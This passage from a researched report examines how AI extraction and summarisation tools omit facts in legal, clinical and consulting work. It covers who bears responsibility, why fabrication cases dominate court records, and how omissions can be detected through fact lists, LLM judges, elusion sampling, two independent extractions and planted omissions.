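Most of the extraction tools that lawyers, consultants and researchers use probably fall outside these rules. The high-risk category covers listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain regulated products, including some medical devices. Its entry on justice covers tools that assist courts with facts and law, so it excludes a law firm's contract review. An ambient scribe would generally qualify only if it counted as a medical device that needs independent assessment. The duties have also been postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2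 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even where Article 14 applies, knowing about automation bias may not prevent it, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works would be harder to meet, and a private firm could adopt it voluntarily.

### Responsibility of firms, suppliers and clients

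A firm decides which tools its staff use, how much time they have and whether they can see the sources. In *Ayinde*, Dame Victoria Sharp called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the two lawyers did not face contempt proceedings, but that courts will in future ask whether leaders have met these responsibilities. Mason, in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI*, notes that most earlier English cases involved individuals who used AI with little oversight, and that *Cork v Smith* alarmed the leaders of many law firms. The judge there suggested that the regulator could also consider what training the junior associate had received. In *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026), Gatehouse Chambers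 expects negligence claims to follow.

A supplier may know about weaknesses that no single reviewer could discover. Fox and colleagues tested one scribe product that regularly left out spoken diagnoses. A doctor would probably take such an omission for a chance error, while the supplier could detect the pattern across thousands of notes.

The supplier can also often prevent such gaps more cheaply. Suppose a tool that cannot read scanned pages has 1,000 customers. If each spent £300 a year checking scans by hand, the total cost would be £300,000 a year, and customers who don't know about the problem won't check at all. If the supplier could spend £20,000 to make the tool flag unread pages, leaving the whole duty with reviewers would make little sense.

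Flemyng and colleagues recognise part of this when they call on developers to publish full evaluations of a tool and clear information about how it works and about its strengths, limitations and possible biases. Yet review authors remain ultimately responsible for their reviews. If a developer publishes nothing useful, review authors can test the tool themselves or do without it, but the position statement gives them no claim against the developer.

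The law may hold the supplier responsible in some cases. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been negligent. The directive covers injury and some damage to property and data. If an AI scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy and the patient has a reaction, she may be able to claim against the supplier, provided she can show that the product was defective. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a tenant who pays a penalty he did not owe could not use it to recover the money.

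Clients also have some responsibility. They often know what a document should contain, and the tenant might remember that his landlord had waived the penalty. The price and deadline they accept affect how thorough a review is. A client can reasonably agree to a quick, tool-based review at a lower fee, but only if the firm explains what its staff will not read. DEWR's agreement to the use of AI for analysing code did not cover court cases and citations.

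The main objection to shared responsibility is that it can leave nobody feeling responsible. *Cork v Smith* is a small example, since the senior associate relied on the partner's check and the partner relied on the associates' research. It seems best to keep one party, normally the firm, fully answerable to the client, and to let it recover part of the loss from the supplier where its contract or the law permits. The client then doesn't have to work out which tool or person caused the gap, and the firm has a reason to negotiate better terms with suppliers and find out how much its tools leave out.

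### Why the known cases concern fabrications

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court and tribunal decisions about content invented by generative AI. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill AI, 2,184 on 10 October. The US entries include 885 involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers, and 116 of those 587 record a professional sanction. Willison (2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) emphasises that the database covers people who were caught.

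The database can't be used to compare fabrications with omissions, because a case normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. Some omissions may be recorded there as misrepresented case law, since a summary can distort a judgment by leaving out the facts that limited it. Barrister Magazine's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* also lists as an error a real case with misstated facts or distorted reasoning.

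*Cork v Smith* and the Deloitte report, neither of which came from the database, were also mainly about fabrications. This is partly because AI tools do fabricate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. A chatbot is also especially likely to invent cases when someone asks it for supporting ones without giving it any source material.

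But differences in what outsiders can detect must also explain much, since omissions were more common than hallucinations in the University of California pilot. Suppose that 1,000 documents contain 20 material omissions and 10 fabrications, and that outsiders find 1% of the omissions and 30% of the fabrications. On average, they will find 0.2 omissions and three fabrications. About 94% of the known errors will be fabrications, even though omissions are twice as common.

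Opponents in a lawsuit have a strong incentive to look for cases the other side left out, and they do, but what they find rarely leads to questions about AI. A lawyer may have left out a case because she thought it irrelevant, preferred others or didn't know about it. There is no comparable innocent explanation for citing a case that doesn't exist, so a judge who discovers such a citation will ask where it came from. In an uncontested application there is no opponent to check the material, which is why Judge Mullen considered courts particularly exposed to being misled there.

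No published decision seems to hold a professional responsible for something an AI tool left out. Such omissions may still have caused losses, since clients may never learn of them and firms can settle claims privately. A client who sued would typically have to show that the source contained the missing item, that a reasonable check would have found it and that it would have changed the outcome. If the organisation has deleted the recording or transcript, the client may be unable to show that the item was there. A court would also need evidence of how many omissions competent reviewers catch to decide what a reasonable check would have found, and hardly any such evidence exists for lawyers and consultants.

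## Ways of reviewing that can find omissions

The reviewer's method affects what a reasonable check would have found. Methods that can find omissions give the reviewer something to compare the draft with, such as a list of expected items, a sample of the documents that the tool rejected, or a second extraction.

### Listing the facts first

A reviewer can read the source before opening the draft, list every item the finished document will need, and then check the draft for each one. The tenant's solicitor would list the landlord's waiver when she read his letter, and later she would only have to check whether the draft mentions it.

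This works for a short file. With a long one, it uses up the time the tool was supposed to save, so researchers have tested whether software can do the listing and checking. They generally use an LLM judge, a large language model that checks another model's output.

Simply asking a language model what is missing doesn't work well. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

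Marking each place where a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports the earlier explanation that a deletion leaves no text for the models to process. Some models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may be least useful for checking an extraction tool that omits little.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better. Ordinary comparison software would have found every missing line, so it is the better choice when the output should match the source word for word. It doesn't help with summaries, which state the same facts in different words.

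In August 2026, Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI evaluation tools, tested that harder task with a benchmark of 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one error. The error is the omission of a fact established in the consultation in 298 pairs, and an added or altered statement in the other 202. The judge receives the transcript and one note at a time. Its score is the share of pairs in which it rates the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

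Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four had instructions to check only whether the transcript supported the note, which would not count an omission as an error. The other four also had to check for missing information, but did little better on omissions, scoring 0.54 to 0.63.

In practice, a reviewer has no clean copy to compare against. When the judges had to decide whether a single note was supported and complete, they rejected 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions and about 32% of the clean ones. Changing the instructions, asking eight times, or having software rewrite the prompt did not produce a usable check.

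The judges ran on low-cost settings that prevented step-by-step reasoning. With more room to reason, one of them improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs. A judge based on a Gemini model also did better with single notes, flagging about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the clean ones. The weakness therefore depends partly on the model and its settings.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having the software make a list. Their first method has four steps:

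1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The second method combines the listing and checking in a single prompt and lets the model reason. The model returns a score out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

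| | Four-step method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its importance and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |

A flag from the four-step method is more useful than the absence of one. If 154 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the rate in Fox and colleagues' census of deployed scribes, the method would flag about 38 of them and about 23 of the other 846. Roughly three in five flags would be right. But 12% of the 939 unflagged notes (116) would still have an omission, compared with 15% of all the notes.

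The way the software combines its findings also affects how many omissions it detects. On a subset of the benchmark, Fox and colleagues averaged the results for all the facts, about 38 per note, into a completeness score. One missing fact barely changes such an average, so the score identified only 7.6% of the notes with omissions. Flagging a note for any missing critical fact identified 20.6%, with the same share of false alarms. A supplier's claim that a note is "97% complete" is therefore of little use to a reviewer who needs to know whether an allergy is missing from it.

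An ordinary judge's result on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63 when the judge had the list of facts but still gave one overall score. Recording a separate answer for each fact raised the result to 0.79. If people work similarly, a reviewer should tick off the items one by one rather than glance at the list and then reread the draft.

Both methods rarely worked when a fact was missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere in the note. The four-step method flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. In most of these notes, the remaining mention was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

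The four-step method is also a poor check for false statements. Adding a false sentence leaves every listed fact in place, so a score based on those facts hardly changes. An organisation that uses this method needs a second check for fabrications.

These methods may have had an advantage on this benchmark, because Fox and colleagues built it by listing the facts in each transcript. They answer that a much simpler list-based judge, which shared no prompts with theirs, ranked the pairs about equally well.

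Results on real notes were less clear. Among 261 notes from deployed scribes, the four-step method flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which the earlier census had confirmed no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions, since the census used a strict standard. After the researchers used real notes to reset the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital would have to reset the threshold using its own notes before relying on either method.

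### Flagging passages in the source

Software can score each sentence in the source and show the reviewer those that seem important but are missing from the draft. In CARE, a version by Bedi and colleagues, a language model rates how important each source sentence is and how well the summary covers it. It does this five times and averages the ratings. CARE flags a sentence if it exceeds one threshold for importance and another for lack of coverage.

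Bedi and colleagues chose these thresholds so that, on average, CARE would leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged. They had to set both together. If an importance threshold lets through 85 of 100 omissions, it meets the target. But if only 80% of those 85 also pass a coverage threshold added afterward, the software flags 68 and misses 32. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold, the average share missed rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the type of document.

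CARE therefore tests pairs of thresholds on documents whose omissions are already labelled. It starts with lenient pairs, moves towards stricter ones, and stops at the first pair for which the data don't give 95% confidence that the target is met. It then uses the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. This requires at least 19 labelled documents, preferably many more.

| Source | Average number of sentences | Share of source sentences flagged | Share of omissions flagged |
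|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 26.4% | 90.4% |
| Consultations | 52 | 29.3% | 88.7% |
| Hospital records | 115 | 62.0% | 89.5% |
| Research articles | 169 | 72.2% | 92.1% |
| Discharge records | 359 | 65.7% | 90.9% |

The reviewer has to read about 15 of the 52 sentences in a consultation, but about 236 of the 359 in a discharge record, so she might as well read the whole discharge record.

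Much of this workload comes from the definition of an omission. GPT-5 labelled 61% of the sentences in the discharge records as important content missing from the summary. Even a perfect scoring model would have to flag about half of the record to catch 85% of those sentences. A narrower definition of what the summary must contain could save more reading than a better scoring model.

The 15% target is also an average. CARE left at least one omission unflagged in 56% to 94% of the long documents, depending on the type. The share it misses also depends on who labels the omissions. When Bedi and colleagues rescored a small set of consultations using clinicians' labels, CARE missed an average of 6.7% of the omissions one clinician identified and 21.0% of those the other identified.

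Scoring cost about $0.87 per record for the longest records. In the clinician trial described earlier, the flags drew attention to more omissions but did not measurably improve the finished summaries.

A hospital that can't send records to an outside service could use an omission detector that runs on an ordinary processor. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) describes one. The software represents words as points in a space where related words lie close together, then flags source words that are far from anything in the summary. It scored 0.91 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall, better than several methods based on GPT-4.

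The test was easy, though, because the researchers created the omissions by removing about half of a report's sentences before summarising it. A real summary may lack only one drug or the word "no", and the study doesn't show whether the software would detect that.

### Sampling what the tool left out

In US litigation, each side has to give the other the documents relevant to the case. Lawyers often select them with search terms or software and check a random sample of the rejected documents. They call the rejected documents the null set, and the percentage of them that are relevant the elusion rate.

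A sample can reveal gaps that nobody suspects. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set. The defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of requested documents were missing. That offer would have helped only with gaps the plaintiffs already suspected.

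The same method works for an extraction tool that sorts documents into those with a certain clause and those without. The reviewer draws a random sample from the second group and reads each document in full. Suppose the tool finds the clause in 400 contracts and rejects 10,000. The reviewer reads 300 of the rejected contracts and finds no such clause. If *p* is the share of rejected contracts that do contain one, the chance of this result is about

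(1 − p)^300

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher. But 1% of 10,000 contracts is 100. If the tool found 400 contracts and missed those 100, its recall is only 80%.

The same clean sample is much less reassuring if the tool has found few contracts. If it found 50 and missed up to 100, recall could be as low as 33%. Reviewers should therefore convert the elusion rate into a number of missed documents and compare it with the number found.

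*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023) shows how a low elusion rate can mislead. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of its 590,706 rejected documents and found two that were relevant, a rate of 0.08%. Its opponent then proposed another search, combining two product words with two people's surnames. The search returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample.

Philip Favro, the special master the court had appointed to settle such disputes, saw this as a reason to doubt the sample. But a sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of including any of the 28, and its rate of 0.08% already implied about 490 missed documents. Because the sample contained only two missed documents, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800.

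Favro also noted that Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes, which may have added hundreds of thousands of irrelevant emails. Adding 400,000 irrelevant emails to a null set of 200,000 cuts the elusion rate by two-thirds without changing the number of missed documents. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search.

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example of how wide the estimates can be. Reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, which suggests that between 60 and 810 remain in the null set and that recall is between 83% and 99%. The article describes this as good enough to defend in court, but it might not be good enough for a buyer who needs to find every contract with a particular clause.

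More certainty requires much more reading. To be 95% confident that the tool missed fewer than ten of the 10,000 rejected contracts, the reviewer would have to read about 2,600 and find no missed contracts among them. At five minutes each, that takes about 217 hours, compared with 25 hours for a sample of 300.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every relevant document in the sample. If she notices only half of them, finding none in 300 is compatible with up to 200 missed contracts, and recall could be as low as 67%. Mistakes among the documents already selected matter too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall and recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have already marked as relevant or irrelevant.

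A random sample is good for estimating how much is missing, but a targeted search is usually better for finding it. The reviewer can, for instance, read all the contracts with the largest customers and sample the rest. If the sample contains a missed clause, she can search the other rejected contracts for its wording.

This method is less suitable for prose summaries, because a summarising tool doesn't sort a file into accepted and rejected documents. The summary may also mention a document but omit something important in it. The reviewer can instead sample pages or letters from the file and check whether the summary includes everything important in each.

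### Comparing two independent extractions

Suppose two independent extractions from the same source find 80 and 70 items, and 56 items are on both lists. Comparing the lists shows that the second extraction missed 24 items and the first missed 14.

It also gives an estimate of what both missed. The second extractor found 56 of the first one's 80 items, or 70%. If the second extractor also found 70% of all the items in the source, its 70 items imply a total of 100:

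80 × 70 ÷ 56 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different items, so about six of the estimated 100 are missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance could put the total anywhere from 94 to about 106.

The calculation assumes that an item on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, both extractors tend to find the obvious items and miss the obscure ones. If the source also had a scanned annex with 20 items that neither extractor could read, the lists would not change and the estimate would still be 100. But the true total would be 120, and both extractors would have missed 26 of the same items instead of six.

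Fox and colleagues' results offer a rough test of how far off the estimate can be. Of their two list-based methods, the single prompt flagged notes with omissions in 77 consultations and the four-step method in 59. Both did so in 52, and at least one did in 84. The formula gives a total of 77 × 59 ÷ 52, or about 87, which suggests that both methods missed only three consultations. But neither method flagged anything in the other 28 of the benchmark's 112 consultations. Unless almost none of those 28 had a note with an omission, the estimate was much too low. That would not be surprising, because both methods list facts from the transcript and use the same family of models to check them.

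Running the same tool twice is even worse. Suppose each run finds 90 of 100 items, and 89 of those items appear in both lists. The formula estimates a total of 91, and the combined lists contain 91 different items, so the review appears complete even though nine items are missing.

The estimate can also be too high. If one list contains a fabrication, the formula counts it as a real item that the other extractor missed. The same happens if the two lists describe one item in different words and nobody matches the entries. The reviewer should therefore check the entries and match duplicates before calculating the estimate.

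It is safest to treat the result as a minimum. An estimate of 20 material items missing from both lists clearly means the work isn't finished, but an estimate of zero may only mean that both extractors missed the same items. A person and a tool are probably a better pair than two similar tools, because they are less likely to do this.

### Habits and rules for reviewers

Reviewers can form their own view of the material before opening the draft. A doctor can write down the three or four most important points from a consultation before she looks at the scribe's note. This takes less than a minute and relies on her own memory of the visit. A consultant can read 20 of her client's 300 files before she reads any summaries. This will also give her a better idea of what the summaries should contain.

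The evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance comes from studies of recommendations. None of the experiments described above tested whether reviewers catch more omissions when they read the source before the draft rather than after it.

A standard checklist takes little effort and works well when the same items matter every time, such as allergies and current medication. For anything unusual, the reviewer needs a list made from the source.

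An incomplete list can also do harm. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found this with AI reviewers in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They asked four models to identify answers that cited a technical standard after a newer one had replaced it. The models received the title, date and abstract of both standards. In some runs, they also received an entry from a record of replacements, half of which the researchers had deleted.

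| Model | Errors caught without the record | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The figures cover only the 24 replacements missing from the record. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for all but Gemma, but it also brought more false alarms. The study tested models on outdated citations, so it doesn't show that people with checklists would miss as many omissions. But a reviewer could easily make the same mistake if she assumes an item is unimportant because it isn't on her list.

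**Planted omissions.** A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch omissions by removing known items from some drafts before review. Somebody records what was removed and restores it before the document goes out. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. This also makes omissions more common in the drafts, which might keep reviewers more alert.

The firm needs a fair number of tests, because if reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted omissions, their true catch rate could be from about 30% to 70%. Planted omissions may also be easier or harder to find than the tool's own. Fox and colleagues' methods performed very differently on real notes, and a firm should expect some difference with human reviewers too. Even so, a rough catch rate for its own staff and documents would be more useful to the firm than one from a study of radiologists.

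Managers can protect time for review, in proportion to the length and importance of the source. A doctor with 20 consultations a day, of 52 sentences each, would need almost two and a half hours to review them at the pace of the unaided clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' trial, and might still miss half of the omissions. It therefore makes more sense to reserve thorough reviews for the documents where an omission would do the most harm. The trial did not vary the time for review, so it cannot show how much more reviewers would find if they had longer.

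A deliverable can explain how the professional used the sources, including which ones nobody read in full. A consultant might write, "We read 30 of the 300 files in full and relied on AI summaries of the other 270. We compared 40 of these summaries with the files and found a material omission in one."

This statement lets the client judge the risk. One omission in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, which would be about 30 of the 230 summaries that nobody compared. The client may also notice that an important file was not among the 30, or remember an event that the report doesn't mention. A general statement that the firm "may use AI tools" doesn't help the client judge the risk or notice such gaps.

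### Which method suits which task

| Task | Suitable method | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical note from a short consultation | The clinician writes down the key points first, and software checks the note against facts in the transcript | Facts that nobody said aloud, or that appear in the wrong section |
| Data extraction for a systematic review | A person and a tool extract independently, and a second person resolves the differences | Items that are difficult for both to find |
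| One kind of clause in thousands of contracts | Lawyers read the most valuable contracts in full and sample those in which the tool found nothing | Clauses that are rare among the smaller contracts |
| Advice based on a single client file | The adviser reads the file and lists what matters before opening the draft | Items whose importance the adviser doesn't recognise |
| Board paper condensed from a technical note | The reviewer lists every assumption in the original note and looks for each one in the paper | Anything that the technical note already lacked |
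| Report based on several hundred varied files | The consultant reads some files first, compares a random sample of the other summaries with their sources, and reports the result | Important facts that appear in only one or two files |

Highlighting source passages is most promising for consultations and other short sources, where it leaves the reviewer with much less to read. For long records, a list of the few items that could change a decision is probably more practical. Planted omissions are useful wherever there are enough similar documents to test.

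The consultant with several hundred files has the hardest task, because no standard list covers them and a decisive fact may appear only once. If one file in 300 contains that fact, a random sample of 40 has a 13% chance of including it. She would do better to ask the client and the people she interviews which events could change her conclusion, and then read the files about those events herself.
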